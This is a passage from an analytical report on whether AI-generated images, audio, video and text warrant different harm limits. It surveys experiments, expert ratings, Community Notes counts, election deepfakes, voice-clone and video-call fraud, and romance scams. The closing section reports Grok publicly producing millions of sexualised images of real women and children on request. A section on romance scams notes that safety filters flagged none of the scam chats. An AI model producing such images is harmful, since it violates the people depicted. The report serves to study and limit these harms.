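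*It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) reviews research on news coverage of terrorism and war. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the three researchers and their colleagues surveyed 4,675 Americans and found that following the coverage for six or more hours a day predicted acute stress better than having been at the scene. People who saw bloody images more often had more symptoms of traumatic stress six months later, even after the researchers controlled for the total amount of coverage people had followed.

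These are correlations, and Holman and colleagues describe a cycle in which distressed people seek out more coverage, which predicts more distress after the next attack. They controlled for earlier mental health problems where they had the data, which makes it less likely that anxious people account for the whole pattern. But the hours of coverage included television, radio, newspapers and social media. The surveys are good evidence that bloody images are worse than other coverage, but they don't show how a written account of the same injuries would compare.

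Content moderators see disturbing material when they review posts flagged by users or software. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Just under a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored between 4 and 5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often.

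The high response rate makes this survey more reliable than earlier ones that relied on anonymous volunteers, but it doesn't separate text from images and video. The moderators most often reported seeing hate speech (77 percent), which can come in any medium, and 34 percent reported child sexual abuse material. Their experience is a poor guide to how a single AI output affects a user, and is more relevant to the people a developer hires to check what its generator produces.

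### The same injury in words and in pictures

Few experiments directly compare words with pictures, and most that do come from research on juries, since judges have to decide whether a gruesome photograph would prejudice a trial. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied the two separately. Just over 100 people read a summary of a murder trial (Wisconsin Law Journal, *the grim power of grim evidence*, 2007). The facts were always the same, but some summaries described the victim's wounds in much more detail, and some included photographs, either of the wounds or of something neutral. The gruesome photographs made readers angrier and intensified their emotions, while the gruesome description had no measurable effect on their emotions or on how often they convicted.

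That is the clearest result in favour of a stricter limit for images, but it comes from one small experiment, and the same researchers had earlier found that words can also matter a good deal. In *The influence of gruesome verbal evidence on Mock Juror verdicts*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2004) reported that 34.4 percent of mock jurors convicted after gruesome verbal evidence, against 13.9 percent without it. Verdicts don't measure distress, so both results can be right, but the 2004 result makes it hard to argue that readers are indifferent to gruesome prose.

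In a later experiment, reported in *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, Salerno and Phalen (2020) told mock jurors about a man suing the maker of a guardrail that had severed his leg in a car crash. Everyone read a description of the injury, and some also saw a picture of the leg. Those who saw the picture felt more disgust. The more disgusted jurors gave more weight to the plaintiff's other evidence and less to the defence's, even where that evidence had nothing to do with the injury, and this made them more likely to find the company liable. The picture didn't change how much money they awarded.

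Salerno and Phalen also cite a meta-analysis of experiments with this design, in which people who saw photographs favoured the prosecution or plaintiff more than people who had only the words. Because these experiments add pictures to a written account, they can't show whether a picture alone upsets people more than a paragraph alone, which is closer to the choice an AI developer faces. The student study *Gruesome evidence* reports that its author knew of no earlier research directly comparing how effectively gruesome words and gruesome pictures produce guilty verdicts. Written trial evidence is also usually dry, whereas a user can ask an AI to make a description as vivid as possible.

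Vivid verbal descriptions of trauma can leave people with unwanted memories. Daniels, Thielemann and Borg (2024), in *Can Listening to a Verbal Trauma Report Induce Intrusions?*, played 61 people a 12-minute recording of a journalist describing the aftermath of four road accidents. The recording worsened their mood and raised their anxiety, and unwanted memories of the scenes came back to them over the following week. Daniels and colleagues had no group that watched a film, but they cite Krans and colleagues (2011), who found that listeners had about as many of these memories in the week afterwards as people who had watched the same traumatic event on film.

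The listeners in these experiments were told to picture the scenes as if they were there. Somebody scrolling past a paragraph wouldn't do that, but a person absorbed in a violent story told by a voice model might. The difference between the jury experiments and the trauma experiments may therefore lie in how hard people were trying to imagine what they heard or read. With a picture, people see the scene without having to imagine it, even if they don't want to.

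### What makes a picture distressing

Realism may be the wrong basis for a harm threshold. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarises two experiments in which gruesome colour photographs made mock jurors more disgusted and more likely to convict. The same photographs in black and white had neither effect. A limit on realism would restrict both versions equally, because people recognise both as recordings, even though only the colour version did harm.

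Holman and colleagues describe an experiment in which students rated gory photographs presented either as real or, with false Hollywood copyright notices and an explanation, as fake. Men rated the "fake" photographs as less negative, but women rated both kinds the same. The participants were all students, and rating a picture as negative isn't the same as being distressed by it. Still, the result is a reason for developers not to rely on an "AI-generated" label to spare viewers distress.

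Strong feelings don't always change opinions. *How Personality Shapes Emotional Reactions to Explicit, Implicit, and Positive Media Images* cites a meta-analysis which concluded that photographs can stir emotion but that negative images had no significant effect on persuasion. Jurors may be more easily swayed because they have somebody in front of them to blame. A developer who treats a picture as dangerous propaganda just because it is shocking may be counting the distress twice, first as a harm in itself and then as evidence that the picture persuades.

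The evidence moderately supports being stricter with gory pictures than with gory paragraphs, mainly for viewers who haven't chosen to see them. A reader can stop after the first unpleasant sentence, while a picture has its effect at a glance. Someone who asks for a wound to illustrate a first-aid course has chosen to see it and gets a larger B from it, so refusing would usually be a mistake. The system could also alter the picture to make it less upsetting. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) evaluated this approach for the images that moderators have to review. If a colour picture is over the cut-off but a black-and-white version is under it, the system can offer that version.

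None of these experiments used sexual material, where the person pictured is the most likely to suffer and the viewer's disgust is often irrelevant.

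## Expert surveys and counts of what circulates

Experiments can show how a fake affects the people who see it, but not how often people make fakes or where the fakes end up. To try to find out, researchers have asked experts which media worry them most and counted the fakes that appear in public.

### How experts rank the media

In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 54 people, mostly AI researchers and disinformation specialists, to rate from 1 to 7 how threatening each medium is as a way to spread disinformation. They also asked separately about politics, health, finance and social life. The 21-expert column in the table comes from Loth and colleagues' earlier paper on the survey, *The Verification Crisis* (2026).

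| Medium | 21 experts, 2025 | All 54 experts | All 54 experts, health only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 6.4 | 6.19 | 5.13 |
| Audio | 5.9 | 5.91 | 5.02 |
| Images | 5.8 | 5.74 | 5.13 |
| Text | 6.1 | 5.57 | 5.80 |

The experts rated video the most worrying medium overall, but they rated text highest for health and audio highest for finance, at 5.65. Their rating of video was 1.18 points lower for health than for politics (6.31), a larger difference than the overall gap of 0.62 between video and text. Taken at face value, these ratings would support ranking the media differently for each subject. Loth and colleagues suggest that text ranked highest for health because people mostly encounter false health claims in writing, as fabricated studies or AI-generated advice.

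The ratings are weak evidence, though. Of the 454 people the researchers contacted directly, 54 responded (11.9 percent), and people who already worried about AI disinformation were probably more likely to answer. None of the 54 worked in Africa or Latin America. The 95 percent confidence intervals for all four media overlap in health, and audio's lead in finance isn't clear either. Even in the overall ratings, the standard deviations imply intervals of about 5.9 to 6.5 for video and 5.2 to 5.9 for text, which just touch.

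The ranking also depended on which experts had answered. Text ranked second among the 21 experts and last among the 54. If the 54 include the original 21, the other 33 must have rated text at about 5.2 on average, almost a full point lower than the original 21 did.

The early respondents' reasons for fearing text may be more useful than their scores. Some worried that easily produced text could fill comment sections with invented people who all seem to agree, which Loth and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". One AI researcher thought personal persuasion by text was a bigger threat to democracy than a fake video, because somebody can debunk the video. The experiments in which typed conversation was more persuasive than champion debaters give that worry some support.

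Loth and colleagues say explicitly that they measured perceptions, not harm. A "threatening" medium might be one whose fakes are likely to succeed, one whose fakes do great damage, or one that people use a lot. The formula for refusing a single output includes the first two, as p and H, but not the third.

The researchers also asked the experts to choose up to three urgent risks from a list, and 78 percent chose "election interference via deepfake video". No option mentioned election interference through fake audio or photographs, so the experts may have been worried about elections rather than video in particular. Forty-six percent chose non-consensual deepfake imagery, a harm that the ratings of each medium don't reflect well because they concern only disinformation.

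### What people object to in a picture

Developers also pay ordinary people, known as annotators, to judge whether outputs are safe. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 annotators and showed each about 50 AI-generated images, along with the written prompts behind them. The full set of 1,000 prompts came from people trying to get harmful pictures out of image generators. Annotators could mark an image as biased, sexually explicit or violent, and they left 5,372 optional comments.

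In many of the comments, annotators described harms that the official categories didn't cover. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that annotators had marked as harmless. Annotators expressed confusion in 168 comments and sadness in 62. Some worried that a picture would bring back another viewer's trauma. Others objected when an image didn't match its prompt.

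Annotators also found technical flaws such as disfigured faces and misplaced body parts disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. This is a problem for a limit based on realism, which would be more lenient towards a distorted face. Another annotator, however, found a figure less scary than its prompt because it looked like something from a video game. An obviously artificial style may therefore reassure viewers, even though failed attempts at realism unsettle them. Wang and colleagues expect many of these flaws to disappear as generators improve.

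Context also affected how annotators judged images. The prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" produced an image that 28 annotators marked as violent and four as harmless. Several pointed out that people who hadn't read the prompt would think the paint was blood, so the image may mislead people other than the user who asked for it.

All the outputs were images, so the study can't show whether annotators would object to different things in a paragraph or a voice. The comments are also a poor measure of how common each complaint is, since a third of the annotators left none and 14 percent left more than 20 each. But annotators also saw the prompts, and some incidentally compared the two media by calling a prompt racist and the resulting image fine. A topic limit that refused every such prompt would therefore block some images these annotators considered harmless.

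Annotators generally thought that the images would harm other people more than themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave an average of 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.13 for harm to others, while women gave 0.98 and 1.21. The annotators may have been right that some viewers are more vulnerable, or they may have underestimated how well other people cope. The experts in the survey by Loth and colleagues also judged a danger mainly to other people, so their ratings could be too high for the same reason.

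### Misleading images and videos on X

Users of the social network X can attach a "Community Note" to a post they consider misleading. X displays the note once enough raters with different political leanings find it helpful. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 notes about misleading images and videos, written between January 2021 and January 2026. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the material into AI-generated content, edited content and "miscaptioned" content, which is genuine but misleadingly presented. They checked 600 cases by hand and agreed with 87 to 95 percent of the labels, depending on the category.

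| AI-generated content on X | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the notes | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| Frequency among viral posts, relative to overall share | 1.56 times | 1.25 times |
| Median time before the first note | 11.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Posts where raters reached agreement on a note | 30.5% | 36.2% |

Most of the misleading images and videos were genuine but miscaptioned. Miscaptioned content accounted for 60 percent of the notes about images and 76 percent of those about videos. Most of the misleading material would therefore still have circulated if every AI company had refused every misleading request. But the share made with AI has been growing, especially for video, and it tended to jump when companies released popular new generators.

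AI-generated images were more over-represented among viral posts than AI-generated videos were. Chrysidis and colleagues counted a post as viral if its total of likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 percent for that month. In a month when 16 percent of the flagged images were AI-generated, an over-representation ratio of 1.56 would mean that about 25 percent of the viral ones were. For videos, the same calculation gives an increase from 13 percent to about 16 percent. So video, the medium that experts feared most, had the smaller advantage in spreading. But AI-generated posts attracted likes more than replies or reposts, and a like isn't evidence of belief, since some people may have liked a picture that they knew was fake.

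Users took about two hours longer to write a first note on AI-generated posts than on miscaptioned ones. Once someone had written a note, raters were more likely to reach agreement on the AI-generated posts, particularly videos. Chrysidis and colleagues think this may be because the fakes contained visible flaws. If so, the difference could disappear as generators improve.

Software is already getting worse at recognising AI-generated images. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The best system was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. RINE, one of the specialised detectors, caught 75 percent of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025. All six systems missed a larger share of the newer AI-generated images, while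 their false alarm rates stayed fairly steady. There was no equivalent test on video.

The test could make detectors look better or worse than they are. It included only AI-generated images that people on X had noticed, so it left out the most convincing ones. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the people who write notes often cite AI assistants as evidence. They mentioned Grok most, and a version of Grok was right only 66 percent of the time in the test.

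### Elections in 2024 and 2026

After many people predicted a flood of deepfakes in the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) reports no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve campaign material. Kapoor and Narayanan also counted chatbots' wrong answers to voters as non-deceptive, although such answers can mislead voters without anyone intending it.

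Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of misinformation about the American election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speeches, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. They conclude that AI changed little, because false stories mainly reach people who already want to believe them, and additional stories compete for the same audience.

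This is a reason to assign a fake political video a lower p, because much of the harm would have happened anyway. The argument is more convincing for a single fake than for many. A campaign can easily afford $300 for one video, but 1,000 videos at that price would cost $300,000. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the other 999 would find no new audience. The virality figures from X are slight evidence against that reply, since AI-generated posts were more likely than other misleading posts to reach a large audience. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the *WIRED* list may have had many gaps, and they treat scams and non-consensual images as separate problems.

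*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because hidden or hostile uses could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. If that is right, the low numbers in 2024 were partly due to fear of punishment, so they aren't evidence that rules are unnecessary.

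By 2026, American campaigns were using AI-generated video on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* identified 33 political advertisements that used AI, 52 percent of which had no disclaimer saying so. By early September the count had reached 164, and 69 percent had no disclaimer (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that the project had counted 220 videos by 11 October, more than 70 percent of them without a disclaimer.

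Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final total was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the advertisements. The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent less than $50,000 on such advertisements in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put spending on all advertising for the 2026 elections above $7 billion by late October, so the known AI advertisements made up less than 3 percent of the total.

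The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than 70 percent. Researchers found advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for AI visuals themselves, so an advertisement that discloses its use of AI was much easier to find than one that doesn't. If 154 of the 220 had no disclaimer and the researchers missed another 100 like them, the real share would be 254 out of 320, or 79 percent. The trend is also hard to interpret, since the share without a disclaimer could have risen only because the researchers got better at spotting AI.

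An advertisement without a disclaimer isn't necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake, while one used it to show a Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. A limit on realism would treat the two uses alike if they looked equally real, even though only the second fabricates an opponent's speech. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be influenced by the misinformation in an advertisement even when they recognise it as AI. A disclaimer would do little to reduce that influence.

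### What the counts leave out

These counts leave out almost all text. Chrysidis and colleagues kept only notes that mentioned an image or video, and the Wesleyan researchers tracked television and online advertisements, not campaign emails or text messages. People are also worse at recognising AI-generated text than AI-generated images, so a count that relied on what people noticed would miss more of the text. The counts are therefore not evidence that AI-generated text is rare or harmless.

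Counting false paragraphs one at a time might not help much. A lie about a vaccine is equally false whether a person or a machine wrote it, but AI adds the ability to produce thousands of versions and address each one to a different reader. To detect the synthetic consensus that some experts fear, researchers would have to look for groups of accounts that behave alike rather than individual posts that look artificial.

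Private messages and phone calls are missing too. Community Notes apply only to posts, and outsiders can't see most of what people share in WhatsApp groups. This affects audio most, because a criminal with a cloned voice usually wants to reach one person and has no reason to post the recording. The X study didn't count audio separately, so it can't confirm or refute the experts' view that audio is the greatest threat in finance.

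A developer couldn't set a threshold from a count of harmful outputs, even a complete one. Suppose people make a million AI videos and 10,000 cloned voices, and 2,000 of each do harm. The counts are equal, but p is 0.002 for the average video and 0.20 for the average voice. With a cut-off of 0.10, the system should make the average video and refuse the average voice. A count also gives every harm equal weight, even though a single phone call can empty someone's bank account, while a fake picture of a shark on a flooded street may fool a million people and cost them nothing.

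Developers could supply some of the missing data. They know how many videos and voices their systems make, which no outside researcher does, and they could follow up a random sample of requests instead of waiting for complaints. They would still have trouble finding out what people did with a file after downloading it.

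## Cases of fraud and election deception

Counts of public posts miss private calls and messages, but police, courts and victims have described some of these in detail. Whether the harm would also have happened in another medium matters for setting a threshold, because p should include only the harm that an output adds.

No single case can prove whether the medium made a difference, because there is no control group that received the same deception by letter instead of video. Failed attempts also rarely reach the police or the news, so the cases don't show how often such scams succeed.

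### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like Joe Biden's. It used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey," and told them to "save your vote for the November election," though people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, shows how little the call cost. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and his father paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls, which isn't the number of people who listened. Kramer spoke of sending the message to 5,000 Democrats.

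The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, not for imitating Biden's voice. He had made the calls appear to come from the phone of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was so serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

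Jurors cleared Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary, so the voter suppression law didn't apply, and that the message never named Biden, who wasn't a declared candidate. Kramer said he wouldn't pay the fine.

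Kramer lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. A federal court ruled that he had broken the Voting Rights Act, a telephone law and two state laws, awarded the voters damages and banned him from making such calls nationwide. He never appeared in court, so the court ruled by default without testing his defence.

None of these proceedings established that the call kept anyone from voting. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, and the FCC needed to show only that Kramer intended to deceive. It is therefore very uncertain how much harm the call did, even though it is one of the best-documented political deepfakes.

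The defence was right that Kramer's script doesn't name Biden. Apart from the catchphrase, only the voice identified him as the speaker, so a text message with the same words would have looked like an anonymous opinion about tactics. Kramer could have signed the message with Biden's name, and some people would probably have believed it. But one woman who received the call told the former party chair that she had heard from President Biden, although her phone had displayed somebody else's name, so the voice seems to have influenced her more than the caller ID did.

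In Kramer's case, audio probably mattered more than AI did. He could have hired an impressionist, so a version made without AI would probably have been cheap, as with the election fakes that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed.

### Voices as identity checks

In the experiments on persuasion, typed conversation changed minds by giving people a lot of information. A cloned voice can work with almost none, because the listener thinks they know who is speaking and may already have strong reasons to do what that person wants. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual summary of complaints about internet crime, describes "distress" scams in which a criminal clones the voice of a relative who seems to be in trouble. A grandmother who thinks her grandson is in jail needs little other information to send bail money.

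The danger of a cloned voice depends much more on whose voice it is than on what it says. "Yes, send it today" is harmless in the voice of an invented character, but in the voice of a company's finance chief it may authorise a payment. A safety filter that checked only the script would not flag it. A developer would learn more by checking whether the user has permission to use the voice.

People also check identity in writing, but they mostly rely on things a text generator doesn't produce. A chatbot can write an email in the finance chief's style, but the criminal still has to break into the chief's account or imitate the address. With audio, the generator produces the voice that the listener uses as proof of identity. This is a good reason to restrict a cloned voice more than the same words as text, even if speech is no more persuasive than writing.

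Limits on AI voices should depend on how closely a voice resembles a particular person, not on how human it sounds. An invented narrator can sound perfectly human without sounding like anyone the listener trusts. Criminals could use that narrator to impersonate an unknown bank clerk, but they could also make the call themselves.

Faces can serve as identity checks too. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes a gang that allegedly used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for loans online. The case involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people. The gang needed only a face that matched the stolen identity, not a persuasive speech.

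The risk falls when people stop accepting a voice or a face as sufficient proof of identity. If a company makes staff confirm requests by calling a number they already have, even a perfect clone of the finance chief may fail. Companies can impose that rule on their employees, but it's harder to get a frightened grandparent to follow it.

### The Hong Kong video call

In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The worker suspected phishing because the email mentioned a secret transaction, according to a CNN story published by KTVZ. He dropped his doubts after joining a video call where the other people looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, and he sent about US$25.6 million in 15 transfers.

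*Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) reports that, according to police, a worker joined a video call in which every other participant was fake. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the people they impersonated on YouTube. They recorded the meeting in advance, so nobody on the screen could answer the worker.

The Hong Kong government adds that the fraudsters gave instructions in the meeting, ended it on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The fraud therefore started and finished with written messages, and the video mainly served to convince the worker that they came from his boss. An incident database would probably still file the whole case under video.

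This case gives the best reason of any here to think that the medium changed the result, because the same worker doubted the email but believed the video call. But the call came second, and a follow-up phone call in the finance chief's voice might have reassured him just as well. He also saw what looked like several familiar colleagues treating the meeting as normal, which may have mattered more than seeing any one face.

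Criminals can steal millions from an organisation without using video. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion of losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. In one case, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, though its bank issued a recall. A fake call adds most to the danger when the target would doubt an email but wouldn't check the request by a separate route.

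The police advised people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, or to test them with questions. Either test would have exposed the recorded meeting. Voice models can now hold a live conversation, so a fluent answer proves much less than it did in 2024. The police also recommended confirming any request for money with a phone call. That still works if the worker dials a number he already had rather than one from the suspicious message.

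### The Carney investment videos

In the summer of 2025, 86-year-old Judy Skene of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which Prime Minister Mark Carney seemed to recommend a cryptocurrency platform. She told CTV News that he promised the Bank of Canada would back an investment of $350. She clicked the link and paid.

Then someone phoned and said her money had already tripled. Over the next few months she invested everything she had, including $300,000 from a mortgage on her home, while a fake account showed her savings almost doubling. She lost about $900,000, and the $350 she paid after seeing the video was less than 0.05 percent of that loss.

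Deborah Friesen, also from Ontario, initially lost more. She was watching craft videos when a similar advertisement appeared. "It looked exactly like Mark Carney," she says in CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026), another CTV News report. She lost $13,000 on the platform. Later, a man began phoning her every day to chat for an hour, at first without asking for money. "He talked to me like he was my best friend," she said. He persuaded her to part with another $70,000.

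Telephone calls therefore preceded most of the losses in both cases, and neither report suggests that the callers used AI. But the amounts that the women paid straight after watching understate the videos' effect. Without the advertisement, Skene would probably never have given the criminals a way to reach her. Suppose a written advertisement with an ordinary photograph of Carney would have attracted half as many victims, and the callers would have taken the same amount from each. Refusing to make the video would then have prevented half of all the losses, including half of the money people paid after months of calls.

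Nobody knows whether the true figure is half, a tenth or almost nothing. Written versions of the scam exist, and the Canadian government's statement to CTV News lists "fabricated articles" alongside deepfake videos and cloned voices. Hong Kong police had identified 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities by the end of May 2024, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. This may leave out people who lost money indirectly, since someone who loses her savings to a caller may not blame the video that led to the call.

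A developer can decide this case without knowing the figure. Hardly any honest user needs a realistic video of a prime minister recommending an investment platform, or a fake news article with the same endorsement, so B and the cut-off are close to zero for both. The medium matters more for general requests to animate a politician's face, where B is higher because such videos can be used for satire and translation.

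### Romance scams by text

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud that relied mainly on written messages. A network very likely based in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. It bought social media advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging service Telegram.

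There, human operators used ChatGPT alongside automated replies. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a bigger payment. The scammers then invented a last fee, which they called the "kill," and blocked him once he had paid all he could.

OpenAI believes the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Most of the evidence comes from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify their claims. The network also used AI to make a logo and a picture of the receptionist, so the operation involved images as well as text. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

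OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second Cambodian network that mixed media in a similar way. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate romantic messages and investment pitches, and they also generated images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. They may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but nobody knows how much they stole.

Without AI, a person would probably type these messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them low-level scammers who had survived human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found targets and built their trust, almost entirely through written chat. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. Video calls were rare, and operators handled them with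 deepfake software or a stand-in. As in Hong Kong, the scammers used video to support an identity they had created in writing.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could replace the typists. For a week, 22 people chatted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46 percent did what it asked, compared with 18 percent for the human operator. With so few participants, the gap could easily be much smaller in practice. Both partners also used the same medium, so the experiment doesn't show whether voice or video would have done better.

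AI also lets a scammer work in languages he doesn't speak. An investigation by the Associated Press and *FRONTLINE*, published in the Altoona Mirror (2026), found that developers had used ChatGPT and Gemini to build software for scam compounds, and that the software works in dozens of languages. Scammers who bought it took in tens of millions of dollars. The investigation doesn't establish how much they would have made without the software, but a worker who speaks only Chinese would struggle to court a victim in Indonesian.

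A threshold for single outputs is nearly useless against this kind of fraud. If a victim loses $5,000 after 500 messages, each message accounts for an average of $10 of the harm, and most are innocuous, such as a question about the victim's day. The Hong Kong meeting, by contrast, was a single production that helped scammers steal over $25 million. Gressel and colleagues ran romance scam conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. A stricter rule for affectionate messages would mostly hinder people who wanted help writing to someone they loved. Developers have a better chance of catching scammers if they review whole accounts, as OpenAI did, because these can contain evidence that honest users rarely produce, such as a list of how much money the user can take from each correspondent.

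### What the official losses include

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. It sorts them by type of crime, and most types involve more than one medium.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share mentioning AI | Uses of AI that the FBI describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | Chat, voice and video |
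| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | Email and voice |
| Romance and family distress | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | Profiles, chat scripts and voice |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | Voice in video interviews |

Victims reported losing about $5 million to distress scams, which rely on a familiar voice. This is the closest available figure for a single medium. It is less than 1 percent of the AI total, but grandparents have less money to lose than companies do, and the FBI doesn't say that every case involved a cloned voice. Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the total. It includes both fake celebrity videos and AI-written chat, and Skene's experience suggests that it would be hard to divide one victim's loss between an advertisement and the conversations that followed.

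Losses averaged about $145,000 in investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $117,000 in the rest. AI may have made the scams more effective. Alternatively, people who lose more may look harder into what happened to them, or ambitious criminals may adopt new tools sooner.

The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, citing total investment losses much higher than those in complaints that mentioned AI. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since plenty of investment fraud may involve no AI, but the FBI is probably right that victims often miss AI's involvement. They are also likely to miss it more in some media than in others. Friesen could find out that the video was fake, because the prime minister never recommended the platform. A man who spent weeks messaging a receptionist on Telegram may learn that she didn't exist and still not know whether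 a person or a machine wrote to him. The figures therefore probably understate fraud by AI-written text more than fraud by AI voice or video.

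## Cases of sexual images made without consent

A sexual image of a real person can do harm even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so realism may matter much less than it does in fraud, which works only if somebody believes the fake. The best-documented episode began in December 2025, when users of X had the chatbot Grok make and publicly post images of real people undressed.

### Grok on X

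xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built Grok into X a year earlier. A user could mention Grok's account in a reply to somebody's photograph, and Grok would answer in the same thread. In December 2025 the company let all users edit images this way.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them in sexual positions. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

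Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that someone who wanted to make and post a fake nude used to need an app, a photograph of the target, a private place to generate the image and a separate site to post it on. On X, the photograph was often there already, and Grok posted the result itself. Because Grok's replies were public from the start, it hardly matters here that philosophers disagree about whether a sexual image wrongs anyone if its maker never shares it.

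### How many images

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65 percent as sexualised images of women, men or children, which scales up to about 3 million.

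A third count was close to the first. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 percent of more than 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81 percent of those showed people who looked like women. That is about 43 percent of all the images.

None of these figures is a count of images made without consent. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the Center did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. It treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so Musk's picture of himself would presumably qualify. Even if one in ten of the 1.8 million images were made without consent, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in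 2023.

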